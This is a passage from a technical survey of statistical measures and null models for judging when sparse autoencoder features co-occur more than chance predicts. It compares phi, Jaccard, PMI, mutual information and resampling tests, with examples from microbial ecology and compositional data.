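Jaccard, Dice and the overlap coefficient do not use $d$, the number of tokens on which neither feature fires. The other measures do, though PMI does so only through the total $N$. Suppose the analyst adds another million tokens of unrelated text on which neither feature of the first pair fires. Jaccard stays at 0.053, and phi hardly changes, from 0.0991 to 0.0995. PMI rises by one bit to 7.6, the odds ratio doubles to 247, and mutual information falls from 0.00054 to 0.00032 bits.

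For rare features that overlap much more than chance predicts, phi is stable because it nearly equals $a/\sqrt{(a+b)(a+c)}$, which doesn't contain $d$. Joint absences can reverse the sign of phi when they are few, as with the two microbes at 10 or 200 empty sites. In an SAE table they are so numerous that adding another million barely changes phi for a strong positive link.

*Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* nevertheless recommends Jaccard over phi for microbes, because a sequencer can miss a species that is present, and a species that could live at a site may never have reached it. Across the study's 844,350 pairs of species from 286 skin samples, Jaccard gave significant associations for 66.4% and phi for 48.3%.

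This difference must come from the different tests that the study applied to phi and Jaccard, not from the measures themselves. When the prevalence of both species and the number of samples are fixed, both measures depend only on the number of shared samples and rise with it, so an exact test would give them the same p-value for every pair. The exact distribution that the study used for Jaccard depends on the total number of samples, including those where both species are absent. Leaving joint absences out of the measure therefore affects how pairs are ranked by strength, but the significance test still depends on them.

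### The ceiling on phi

Phi reaches 1 only if two features fire on exactly the same tokens, which requires equal firing rates. Suppose that A is the rarer feature. The overlap $p_{AB}$ can't exceed $p_A$, and putting $p_{AB} = p_A$ into the formula for phi gives

$$\varphi_{max} = \frac{p_A - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}.$$

For rare features, this maximum is roughly the square root of the ratio of the smaller firing rate to the larger. If one feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and only where another that fires on 10% is also active, their phi is only 0.095. The two could be a child and its parent, such as a feature for a particular kind of contract and one for legal text. Yet their phi is slightly lower than that of the first pair above, which shares only a tenth of its firings. A graph that keeps edges with phi above 0.5 can't link any two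 rare features whose rates differ by more than a factor of about four.

Phi's lower limit also depends on the firing rates, which complicates a result in *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026). Levinson trained an SAE with a penalty meant to make each feature represent a single concept, and the penalty lowered the average absolute value of phi over about 209 million pairs by 7.5%, from a baseline of 0.00227. If rare features never fire together, the absolute value of phi is close to the geometric mean of their rates. Training that made the rates more unequal would therefore lower the average, even if the same features still never fired together. Levinson's claim that changes in firing rates do not by themselves change phi is true of independent features, for which phi is always zero, but not of features like these.

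Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the result, because the averages of four ordinary SAEs differed by only about 0.00001. The penalty also raised the score on an automated test of feature descriptions by 7.6%. This is better evidence that the features became more specific, because the test does not use phi.

### Three ways around the ceiling

One remedy is to divide phi by its maximum. For positive associations this gives

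$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi_{max}} = \frac{P(B\mid A) - p_B}{1-p_B},$$

where A is again the rarer feature. Geneticists know this ratio as Lewontin's D′. It is 1 for the nested pair and 0.099 for the first pair, which puts them in a more sensible order.

However, $P(B\mid A)$ is the overlap coefficient, so for rare features the corrected phi and the overlap coefficient are practically the same. They differ when B is common. A dense feature active on 40% of tokens has an overlap coefficient of about 0.4 with every rarer feature that is independent of it, whereas the corrected phi is zero. Neither measure accounts for the amount of evidence. If a feature fires once in the whole corpus, on a token where a 10% feature is also active, both give the maximum score of 1, although this overlap would happen by chance one time in ten.

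The overlap coefficient also doesn't show which feature contains the other. Reporting both conditional firing probabilities preserves this information. For the nested pair, they are $P(B\mid A) = 1$ and $P(A\mid B) = 0.01$. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) used conditional co-activation to arrange the features of image models into trees, but for one SAE design the conditional rates were too low to build a tree.

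Conditional probabilities are a flawed measure of association because they include the base rate. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) calculates how often every other feature fires when a given feature does, rescales these rates to add up to one, and takes their entropy to measure how evenly they are spread. If the features are independent, each rate before rescaling equals the other feature's base rate, so a few dense features can account for much of the total despite having no association with the given feature. Dividing each rate by the other feature's base rate would correct this, but the result is the ratio inside PMI, which is unstable for rare features.

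Jaccard's ceiling is $p_A/p_B$, which is lower than phi's and equals 0.01 for the nested pair. That makes it unsuitable for finding parents and children but useful for finding duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* treats sibling features with a Jaccard above 0.5 as potentially redundant. Two equally common features must share more than two thirds of their firings to exceed that threshold. In one SAE for the image model CLIP, about 1,700 features exceeded it, mostly at the lower levels of the tree.

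A low Jaccard is harder to interpret. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new SAE design with ordinary ones and counts a feature as new if its best match among the ordinary features has a Jaccard below 0.1. The paper acknowledges that rarity inflates this count, since random sets of rare firings routinely fall below 0.1. The first pair would also fall below 0.1, even though its overlap is 100 times the expected amount.

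### The same odds at different firing rates

One way to define equal strength of association at different firing rates is an equal odds ratio. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, shows that multiplying a row or column of the contingency table by a constant changes the firing rates but not the odds ratio. Williams calculated PMI at several rates for an odds ratio of 16. The table below adds the other measures, with both features firing at the same rate.

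| Firing rate of both features | PMI (bits) | Phi | Jaccard | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 2.29 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.086 |
| 1% | 3.64 | 0.12 | 0.067 | 0.0031 |
| 0.1% | 3.96 | 0.015 | 0.0078 | 0.00004 |

As features get rarer, PMI grows and the other measures shrink, mutual information by a factor of several thousand. So if an analyst draws a graph with one threshold for all pairs, the choice of measure determines whether rare or common features get most of the edges.

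This also happens in ordinary data. In the Sheffield smallpox data that Williams uses, 11.7% of the patients were unvaccinated, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying is 2.30 bits. If half the patients had been unvaccinated, with the same death rate in each group, the PMI would have been 0.87 bits, the mutual information would have risen from 0.108 to 0.205 bits, and the odds ratio would have stayed at about 19. A change in the mix of texts in a corpus can alter PMI in the same way, with no change in how one feature depends on the other.

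Mainali and colleagues make a similar argument against the Jaccard index, which can have the same value for a strong positive and a strong negative association. For example, two species that each occupy 80 of 100 sites must share at least 60, so their Jaccard index can't be lower than 0.6. Two species that each occupy 8 of the 100 sites and share 6 also score 0.6, although chance predicts less than one shared site.

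The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Mainali and colleagues reanalysed plant records from 16 islands in the Tuscan Archipelago, which an earlier study had used to compare the species present before and after 1950. Larger islands appeared to have changed more when measured with Jaccard, contrary to the standard theory of island communities, but less when measured with the logarithm of the odds ratio. Jaccard depends on how common species are, which is a reason to distrust the original result, although agreement with a theory doesn't prove that a measure is right.

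The odds ratio has its own serious weakness when a cell is empty. It is zero for features that never fire together and infinite for nested features. In *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a software package for this measure, Mainali and Slud (2025) replace an infinite log odds ratio with $\pm\log(2N^2)$, which is about ±28 for a million tokens. They warn users to treat these values as essentially infinite and recommend reporting the finite end of a one-sided confidence interval instead.

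This advice is especially useful for rare features. If two features each fire 1,000 times in a million independent tokens and never together, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from zero to about 3, so the data are compatible with even a moderate positive association. If each fires 10,000 times, the upper end is about 0.03, which is strong evidence of exclusion, yet the replacement value is −28 in both cases.

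For rare features with little overlap, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of observed to expected overlap, so it ranks pairs much as PMI does. It therefore doesn't protect against one-off coincidences.

NPMI only partly removes the preference for rare features. Two features with the same firing rate $p$ pass a cut-off of 0.6 if they share more than $p^{1/4}$ of their firings. The required share is 56% at a firing rate of 10%, 18% at 0.1%, and 4% at three in a million. Some of this preference may be useful, because a coincidence of rare events is more surprising. Williams notes that drug regulators use the ratio inside PMI to look for side effects. But they have also needed statistical methods that pull ratios from small counts towards those of the other pairs.

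Damani and Ghonge (2013), in *Appropriately Incorporating Statistical Significance in PMI*, tried a simpler correction, multiplying PMI by the square root of the more common word's count. This matched human judgements of words and sentences better than plain PMI did on three of four datasets. In the two worked examples, the first pair scores 210 and the second 29, which is the desired order. However, the score grows with corpus size, so it no longer measures strength of association alone.

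### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount that knowing whether A fires reveals about whether B does. With 1 for active and 0 for silent, it is

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{i,j\in\{0,1\}} P(A=i,B=j)\,\log_2\frac{P(A=i,B=j)}{P(A=i)\,P(B=j)}.$$

Mutual information is zero for independent features and positive for all others, whether they fire together more or less often than expected by chance. Its values are small for rare features because it cannot exceed the entropy of the rarer feature, which is only 0.0114 bits at a firing rate of 0.1%. The first pair reaches about 5% of that limit.

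An approximation makes both properties easier to see. If the features are rare, share only a small part of their firings, and fire together $k$ times as often as chance predicts, then

$$I \approx p_A p_B\,\frac{k\ln k - k + 1}{\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

The numerator is zero at $k = 1$ and rises on both sides. Below $k = 1$, it reaches at most 1, when the features never fire together. Above $k = 1$, it reaches 1 at $k \approx 2.7$ and about 360 at $k = 100$. Complete exclusion therefore scores no higher than a mild positive association, which helps explain why mutual information failed to detect negative links in Cougoul and colleagues' simulations. Williams mentions that checking whether the observed overlap is above or below the expected overlap restores the sign. However, this doesn't make exclusion any easier to detect.

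Moore shows that the likelihood-ratio statistic $G^2$, a standard test of independence, is $2N$ times the mutual information in natural units (one natural unit is about 1.44 bits). If the corpus doubles in size and all the proportions stay the same, $G^2$ doubles because it measures the evidence for an association, while mutual information does not change because it measures the association's strength.

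For the two worked examples, $G^2$ is 743 and 22. The older chi-squared statistic, which equals $N\varphi^2$, is 9,821 and 111,110, so it makes the single coincidence in the second pair look like much stronger evidence. The exact probability of at least one shared token in that pair is about 9 in a million. The usual chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of about 3 in a million for 22, which is fairly close, but a far too small one for 111,110.

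The link with $G^2$ also explains why estimates of mutual information are too high in small samples. Chance makes the observed overlap differ a little from the expected one, and a difference in either direction raises the estimate. For independent features that are not too rare, $G^2$ averages about 1, so the estimated mutual information averages about $0.72/N$ bits instead of zero. This bias is negligible for a million independent tokens, but for the 139 ocean samples in Wang and Tu's table it is 0.005 bits, nearly ten times the value for the first pair. For text, the relevant $N$ may be closer to the number of passages than to the number of tokens.

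Some analysts want to keep the magnitudes, which they can do by sorting the activations into bins. The zeros need a bin of their own. If one simply divides all tokens into ten equally full bins, every boundary falls at zero for a feature that is silent 99.9% of the time. With a separate bin for zeros, mutual information splits exactly into four parts:

$$I = I_{\text{firing}} + p_A\,I(M_A;B\text{ fires}\mid A\text{ active}) + p_B\,I(M_B;A\text{ fires}\mid B\text{ active}) + p_{AB}\,I(M_A;M_B\mid\text{both active}).$$

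The first part is the on/off value. The next two reflect whether one feature is stronger or weaker when the other is active, and the last reflects whether their strengths are related on shared tokens. None of the four can be negative, so binning never lowers the score.

Part of the increase is bias, which is roughly $0.72\,(m-1)^2/N$ bits with $m$ bins per feature, including the one for zeros. Ten bins would add about 0.00006 bits to the first pair's score, or 11% of its on/off value, even if the magnitudes were unrelated. Most of this comes from the last part of the formula, where 100 shared tokens are spread over 81 combinations of bins. Such a pair can probably support only two or three bins for the active values.

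### What counts as firing

All of these measures depend on when a feature counts as active. Researchers often apply a threshold on top of the SAE's own. Li and colleagues, for example, counted a feature as firing only if its activation exceeded 1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* works with activations that can be negative, and repeats its Jaccard comparison separately for non-zero, positive and negative values. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* counted a species as present only if it had more than 100 reads, and reports that its results were not very sensitive to this threshold.

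Levinson had to set a threshold because the SAEs in that study keep the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on one token can depend on the others in the batch. Levinson used 5 million tokens to set a fixed threshold for each feature at the point where false firings and missed firings are equally common.

A threshold can strengthen or weaken a link, depending on how strong the features are on the tokens they share. Suppose that an analyst raises the threshold until each feature in the first pair fires 500 times instead of 1,000:

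| Strength on the shared tokens | Shared tokens left | Phi | Jaccard | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 100 | 0.099 | 0.053 | 6.6 |
| Mostly weak | 10 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 5.3 |
| Unrelated to sharing | 25 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 6.6 |
| Always strong | 100 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.6 |

Phi ranges from 0.02 to 0.20 across the three possible outcomes. Phi and Jaccard fall by about half even if the magnitudes are unrelated to the overlap, because the threshold removes firings from each feature independently and leaves only a quarter of the shared tokens. PMI does not change in that case, so it is better for comparing thresholds. If enough shared tokens remain, a rise in PMI at a higher threshold suggests that the features are stronger when they fire together.

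A single threshold for the whole dictionary also affects features unequally. If one feature typically reaches 2 and another 50, a threshold of 1 removes many firings of the first and hardly any of the second. Setting each feature's threshold as a fraction of its typical activation avoids this. Building the table at two or three thresholds is useful with either approach, because a link that appears at only one of them may be due more to the threshold than to the features.

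### The measures compared

The last column gives the values for the nested pair, in which a 0.1% feature always fires inside a 10% feature.

| Measure | Uses joint absences? | What leaves it unchanged | Main weakness | Nested pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | yes, but they matter little for strong links between rare features | swapping A and B | low ceiling when firing rates differ | 0.095 |
| Phi divided by its maximum | yes | swapping A and B | can reach 1 on one event | 1 |
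| Jaccard and Dice | no | adding tokens where both are silent | chance level rises with firing rates | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| Overlap coefficient | no | extra firings of the commoner feature alone | high for any pair with a dense feature | 1 |
| Conditional firing probabilities | no | for P(B given A), anything on tokens where A is silent | include the base rate | 1 and 0.01 |
| Odds ratio | yes | rescaling rows or columns of the table | zero or infinite if a cell is empty | infinite |
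| PMI | yes, through the total | removing firings of either feature at random | very high for one-off coincidences | 3.3 bits |
| NPMI | yes, through the total | swapping A and B | a fixed cut-off is more lenient for rare features | 0.33 |
| Mutual information | yes | exchanging "active" and "silent" | no sign, and tiny for rare features | 0.0033 bits |

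## Telling real overlap from chance

A weak association can have stronger evidence behind it than a strong one. Suppose two features each fire on 10% of a million tokens and share 10,500 of them, where independence predicts 10,000. Phi is only 0.006, but an excess this large would arise by chance about once in 70 million trials. If two features instead fire on three tokens each and share one, phi is 0.33, yet chance would produce that overlap 9 times in a million. Mainali and colleagues therefore measure strength with the log odds ratio and keep the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under a null model, for testing.

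### Keeping both firing rates fixed

The usual null model for on/off data keeps the number of firings of each feature, $n_A$ and $n_B$, and drops B's firings onto the $N$ tokens at random. The number of shared tokens $X$ then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X=k) = \binom{n_A}{k}\binom{N-n_A}{n_B-k}\bigg/\binom{N}{n_B}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to place B's firings, and the numerator counts those that put exactly $k$ on A's tokens. Adding the probabilities of the observed overlap and all larger overlaps gives the p-value of Fisher's exact test for a positive association. Huygens knew the distribution from gambling problems in 1657. Ecologists call the same calculation Veech's co-occurrence model.

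Mainali and colleagues state that the model assumes each species is equally likely to occupy any row, the two species occupy rows independently, their totals are fixed, and presences and absences are recorded correctly. They also prove that the model holds for any arrangement of A's firings, as long as B's fall at random relative to them.

Ecologists often add a filter, but two common ones work badly for features. *Host species and environment drivers of ectoparasite community of rodents* dropped pairs with an expected overlap below 1. In a million tokens, that would drop any pair of features whose firing rates average less than about 0.1%. *Lifestyle and the presence of helminths is associated with gut microbiome composition* also considered whether the overlap differed from expectation by 10% of the number of sites. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens could never reach that difference,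 even if it always fired with its partner.

### The disagreement over skin microbes

*Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* found more significant pairs with Jaccard than with phi in its 286 skin samples. To keep the chance of even one false link at 5%, it required a p-value below 0.05/844,350, or about 6 in 100 million. All the significant associations were positive. Of the pairs significant with phi, 14% were not significant with Jaccard, while 37.4% of those significant with Jaccard were not significant with phi.

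Most of the disagreement between Jaccard and phi came from rare species. When one species occurred in fewer than 10% of samples and the other in more than 20%, Jaccard detected many pairs that phi missed. The reverse happened when both occurred in fewer than 10%. The study attributes this to joint absences, which raise phi when both species are rare. But an exact test would give the same result for both measures, so the mismatch must come from testing Jaccard against the hypergeometric distribution and phi against a textbook null model, presumably the usual large-sample approximation.

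That approximation would produce both patterns. If a species occurs in 24 samples, all of them among the 143 samples of a common species, the approximate p-value is 3 in 10 million, which is above the study's threshold, while the exact one is about 4 in 100 million, which is below it. If two species occur in four samples each and share three, the approximate p-value is around $10^{-36}$, but the exact one is 4 in a million, far above the threshold. So the 14% and 37.4% probably reflect the approximation's inaccuracy for rare species more than any difference between phi and Jaccard.

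The study's criticism of the standard test for Jaccard is more convincing. That test gives each of the $a+b+c$ rows where at least one species is present a 1/3 probability of being shared. This would be correct if every species occurred in half of the samples, because $a$, $b$ and $c$ would then be equal on average. But for two independent species with prevalence $p$, the expected Jaccard is about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.67 at a prevalence of 80% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. The test therefore produces false positive links between common species and false negative links between rare ones. If two features each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens and share 100, independence predicts one shared token, but the test's expected count is 633, so it would classify the features as strongly exclusive.

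Of 41 publications that cited the standard test, ten used it or a similarly flawed one, three applied an arbitrary cut-off, and 24 did not test their Jaccard values.

### Which absences to count

The study argues against counting joint absences partly because a species may have been missed or may never have reached a site. Another reason is that researchers who know little about a microbe's habitat may sample many places where neither species could live, just as a corpus can contain irrelevant text. The median pair of skin bacteria was jointly absent from 77% of samples, compared with 50–73% in seven surveys of larger organisms.

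However, the overlap expected by chance depends on joint absences. Two features that each fire on 100 tokens and share 10 have a Jaccard of 0.053 whatever the corpus size, but the overlap expected by chance is 10 tokens in a corpus of 1,000 and 0.1 in a corpus of 100,000. Irrelevant text is therefore better handled by restricting the table to relevant documents, as in the legal-text example, and counting the joint absences that remain. The argument from missed detections is also weaker for an SAE, because its zeros are repeatable.

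### Billions of pairs

If each of the 131,000 features in a dictionary fired independently three times in a million tokens, about 77,000 of the 8.6 billion pairs would overlap by chance, each with a p-value of at most 9 in a million. Features this rare exist. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) ran an SAE of this size for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens from RedPajama. On average across layers, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%.

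The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, used in the skin study, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 8.6 billion pairs, the threshold becomes $6 \times 10^{-12}$. In a sample of a million tokens, two features that each fire three times would have to share all three tokens to pass. Two features that each fire 1,000 times would need to share 14, which is still a weak association. Exclusion is harder to establish, because a complete lack of overlap would pass only if both features fired on at least 0.5% of the tokens.

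False discovery rate control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false links among those the analyst accepts, instead of the chance of any false link at all. The most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ pairs, where $q$ is the tolerated share of false links. If 10 million of the 8.6 billion pairs pass at $q = 5\%$, the cut-off is about 6 in 100,000. A single coincidence between two features with three firings each would then count as a discovery.

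The procedure allows for about 500,000 false links in that graph, and they aren't spread evenly. Links between very rare features could be mostly false even if nearly all links between common ones are real. Running the procedure separately for groups of pairs with similar expected overlap would reduce this problem, and the grouping requires only the firing rates. The 5% guarantee depends on the tests being independent or positively dependent in certain ways. A version that works under any dependence makes the cut-off about 23 times stricter for this many pairs.

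### Features that fire in bursts

These corrections assume correct p-values, but p-values for text are often wrong because tokens are not independent draws. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond Word Frequency*, measured the distances between successive uses of a word in online discussion groups and other texts. The words came in bursts separated by lulls, unlike random events with a constant rate. Serrano, Flammini and Menczer (2009), in *Modeling Statistical Properties of Written Text*, describe bursts of rare words within particular documents, a pattern that random null models lack.

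SAE features behave similarly. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* found that a feature's signal fades more slowly in natural documents than in text spliced together from unrelated sentences, so part of the persistence must come from the document as a whole. It also found that the rate of decay varied widely between features. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that features persist longer in deeper layers. When they removed the persistent features from the activations, the correlation between distant tokens fell. Because persistence varies by feature and by layer, no single correction can suit every feature in a dictionary or every layer of a model.

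Bursty firing can make a p-value far too small. Suppose that two independent features each fire on 1,000 of a million tokens, in 10 bursts of 100 consecutive tokens. The expected overlap is still one token, but in about 98% of cases the features share no tokens, and in the other 2% they share about 50 on average. The true probability of an overlap of 50 or more is about 1%, but the hypergeometric test gives it a p-value below $10^{-60}$. In a dictionary of 131,000 such features, about 87 million pairs would overlap this much by chance, and all of them would remain significant after Bonferroni correction.

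A standard result for time series gives the approximate number of independent tokens that the data are worth for a given pair:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{\tau \ge 1}\rho_A(\tau)\,\rho_B(\tau)},$$

where $\rho_A(\tau)$ is the correlation between A's firing on one token and its firing $\tau$ tokens later. In the example, a million tokens are worth about 15,000. The two correlations are multiplied, so if B fires without any memory, A's bursts do no harm. This agrees with the proof that only one feature has to be placed at random. The formula gives only the variance, though, and overlaps that are usually 0 and occasionally 50 are far from a normal distribution. It is safer to generate the null distribution from the data.

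### Shuffling tokens, shifting series and permuting documents

The simplest way to tell real overlap from chance is to shuffle one feature's activations across all tokens and recompute the measure many times. For on/off data, this only reproduces the hypergeometric distribution, with more computation. Shuffling can also test measures that use activation magnitudes, but it breaks up bursts of activation. In the related problem of testing whether a series is correlated with its own past, *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) reports that a permutation test's error rate can be far from the nominal level even in very long series.

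Shifting a feature's whole series by some number of tokens keeps its bursts intact. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a special case of permutation testing, designed to preserve dependence over time. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proved that it can be made safe under one main condition: one of the two series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. The test compares the association at the true alignment with the values after every shift from $-S$ to $S$ steps. If $m$ of these $2S+1$ values, including the unshifted one, are at least as large as the unshifted one, then for independent series

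$$P(m \le M) \le \frac{M}{S+1}.$$

Harris tried the shift test on pairs of on/off series with 300 steps, in which each series jumped to a random state with probability 0.1 at every step. Fisher's exact test usually rejected independence even when the series were independent. With $S = 19$ and the log odds ratio as the measure, the shift test wrongly rejected independence in only 10 of 1,000 simulations, and it detected a real association in 869 of 1,000.

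A circular shift moves the tokens that fall off the end back to the beginning. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC** (2026) computes all circular shifts of a pair at once with a Fourier transform, but notes that the test is valid only if shifting leaves the null distribution unchanged. A corpus sorted by source, with all the code first for example, would violate this condition. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), a paper on brain recordings, adds that small shifts leave slowly varying series partly aligned and that short recordings don't allow enough independent shifts. A large corpus should allow plenty, except for features that fire in only a few documents.

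Shifting also moves bursts across document boundaries. If two independent features each fire throughout whole documents of equal length, their real overlaps always cover a full document, but overlaps after a shift usually cover only part of one. The variance of the overlap estimated from shifted data is therefore about a third too small, and the test gives too many links.

Permuting whole documents avoids this. The analyst pairs A's activations in each document with B's activations from a different document, chosen at random. Neuroscientists do the same with repeated trials of an experiment, and *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) points out that this also tests whether the trials are interchangeable. Documents that differ in length are not interchangeable, so permuting among documents of similar length helps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such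 a baseline for single features in *Beyond Token Scale*. They measured how often a feature fired in two adjacent chunks of one document and subtracted the rate for chunks of matching length shuffled across documents.

| Scheme | What it preserves | What a small p-value indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle tokens | firing rates and magnitudes | association, or merely bursts in both features |
| Shift the whole series | also the bursts, but not their position in documents | association, if one series is stationary |
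| Permute documents | each feature's full pattern within a document | the features favour the same documents, or the same tokens in them |
| Shift within each document | how often each feature fires in each document | alignment on particular tokens, beyond a shared preference for documents |

The last two schemes can disagree without either being wrong. Two features for football, one for players' names and one for scores, would stand out when the analyst permutes documents and might show nothing when the analyst shifts them within documents, because they rarely fire on the same token. (None of the four schemes suits microbial shares, which no longer add up to one after each taxon has moved separately.)

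Resampling also limits how small a p-value can get. With a million circular shifts, the p-value cannot fall below 1 in a million, so no pair could pass a Bonferroni threshold of $6 \times 10^{-12}$. With false discovery rate control at 5%, about 172,000 pairs would have to reach that minimum before any passed. To save computing time, an analyst can run the hypergeometric test first and resample only the pairs that pass, as long as the correction still counts all 8.6 billion pairs.

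### Tokens with many active features

Features also overlap more when some tokens activate more features than others. If the number of active features per token has a standard deviation of $c$ times its mean, and each feature's chance of firing is proportional to that number, two otherwise unrelated features fire together $1 + c^2$ times as often as the hypergeometric model predicts. For example, if half the tokens have 67 active features and the other half have 201, such pairs fire together 25% more often than predicted. A TopK design avoids this by activating the same number of features on every token.

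Null models that preserve these row totals come from a dispute about birds. In 1975 Jared Diamond argued that competition explained which bird species lived together in the Bismarck Archipelago and why some pairs never shared an island. Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied in 1979 with randomly generated archipelagos in which each species kept its number of islands and each island kept its number of species. Many of Diamond's patterns appeared there too, even though the randomization included no competition. Critics answered that competition may have shaped those totals, so fixing them could hide part of the effect being tested.

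Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species Co-occurrence*, applied this kind of null model to 96 published tables of plants and animals. Their algorithm finds two species and two sites where each species occupies a different site, then swaps the species, which leaves all the totals unchanged. To measure segregation, they multiplied the number of sites with only the first species of a pair by the number with only the second, and averaged over all pairs. The real tables scored 2.63 standard deviations above the random ones on average, so species shared sites less often than chance predicts. The null model does not guarantee this result, since *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes Does Not Conform to Competitive Exclusion–Based Assembly Rules* used the same approach with 10,000 random tables and did not find the pattern Diamond predicted.

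*Temporal dynamics in animal community assembly during post-logging succession in boreal forest* notes that fixing the row totals tends to turn up more negative associations than a null model that treats all sites alike. Going by the formula above, this is probably because rows with many species raise the expected overlap. Swapping has two drawbacks for SAE features. First, it would take vastly more swaps than the 1,000 Gotelli and McCabe made before they began to collect random tables, because a million tokens with 134 active features each contain 134 million firings. Second, swaps between arbitrary tokens break up the bursts. Allowing swaps only within a document would at least preserve how often each feature fires in each document.

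### Chance and shared causes

Even a null model that preserves all of this can only rule out chance. Gotelli and McCabe considered the pattern in their 96 tables established, but not its cause, because species may also live apart if they need different habitats or evolved in different places. Likewise, the link in the Pile between software features and question-and-answer formats would pass any sound test, since StackExchange does not contain both by chance.

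An analyst can build a suspected cause into the null model. The boreal forest study compared the associations it found under an ordinary null model with those it found under one that accounted for each species' habitat preferences. For the Pile, the equivalent is to permute documents only within the same source. But this requires a source label for each document, and a corpus has no labels for many of the things that could make two features fire together, such as the writer's intent or the level of formality.

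## Fixed totals and the false correlations they create

Dividing two unrelated measurements by the same third number is enough to make them correlate. In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson cautioned against reading meaning into correlations between ratios that have a part in common, a warning that Friedman and Alm (2012), in *Inferring Correlation Networks from Genomic Survey Data*, repeat for microbiologists. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives the size of the effect. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ are independent, and $v_i$ is the standard deviation of $X_i$ divided by its mean, the correlation between $X_1/X_3$ and $X_2/X_3$ is approximately

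$$\frac{v_3^2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2+v_3^2)(v_2^2+v_3^2)}},$$

which is 0.5 when all three vary equally. Yule's example is a set of bone measurements grouped in threes at random. The ratios correlate even though the three bones have nothing to do with each other.

### Closure in numbers

Ecologists who turn counts into shares divide every count by the sample's total, and each taxon is itself part of that total. Suppose that taxon A doubles between two samples while B and C stay the same:

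| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in sample 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| Share in sample 1 | 83.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Cells in sample 2 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 220 |
| Share in sample 2 | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 100% |

The shares of B and C fall together by almost half, so the two unchanged taxa appear positively associated with each other and negatively associated with A. The mistake can't be detected from the shares alone, because a second sample of 100, 5 and 5 cells would have produced the same shares. Aitchison's *Compositional Data Analysis* makes the same point with a planter that holds more water relative to soil and seed in the morning than it did the night before. Rain may have added water, or wind may have blown away soil and seed.

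Measurements from yeast show how badly this can go wrong. *Proportionality* (Lovell, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues, 2015) used absolute amounts of 3,031 messenger RNAs (the molecules that carry instructions for making proteins) at 16 times after the cells lost a key nutrient. Over the first three hours, 1,399 of the RNAs became scarcer in absolute terms while their shares rose. One pair with a strong positive correlation in absolute amounts had an almost opposite correlation in shares. Shares and amounts would have given the same correlations if the total amount of messenger RNA had stayed constant, but it changed a great deal.

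The constraint also has an exact form. If the shares $x_1, \dots, x_D$ always add up to 1, the covariance of any share with their sum is zero, because a constant has no covariance with anything. Writing out the sum gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = 0.$$

Each row of the covariance matrix therefore adds up to zero, so every share that varies must have a negative covariance with at least one other. (The matrix also has no inverse, which is a problem for methods that need one.) If all the variances are equal, each share's correlations with the others add up to −1, so their average is $-1/(D-1)$. That is −0.5 for three taxa but only −0.02 for 50. *How negatively correlated can a collection of random variables be?* proves that no set of $D$ variables can have a lower average correlation than this, with or without a fixed total.

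### Why one dominant taxon does most of the damage

An average of −0.02 would hardly matter, but the total need not spread evenly over the pairs. Let $R$ be the share left over by a dominant taxon, and let $q_i$ be the part of this remainder that belongs to taxon $i$, so that $x_i = R\,q_i$. If the size of the remainder is unrelated to how the other taxa divide it, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j) = \mathrm{Var}(R)\,E[q_i]\,E[q_j] + E[R^2]\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_i,q_j).$$

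The term with $\mathrm{Var}(R)$ is positive because all the minor taxa gain when the dominant one shrinks. The other term is usually small and negative, since the $q_i$ also add up to 1. For example, if there are 49 equally common, unrelated minor taxa, and $R$ and each $q_i$ have a standard deviation equal to its mean, then any two of the minor taxa have a correlation of 0.32, compared with −0.02 if $R$ were constant. Friedman and Alm drew a network edge wherever the absolute correlation exceeded 0.3, so their rule would falsely link all 1,176 pairs of minor taxa.

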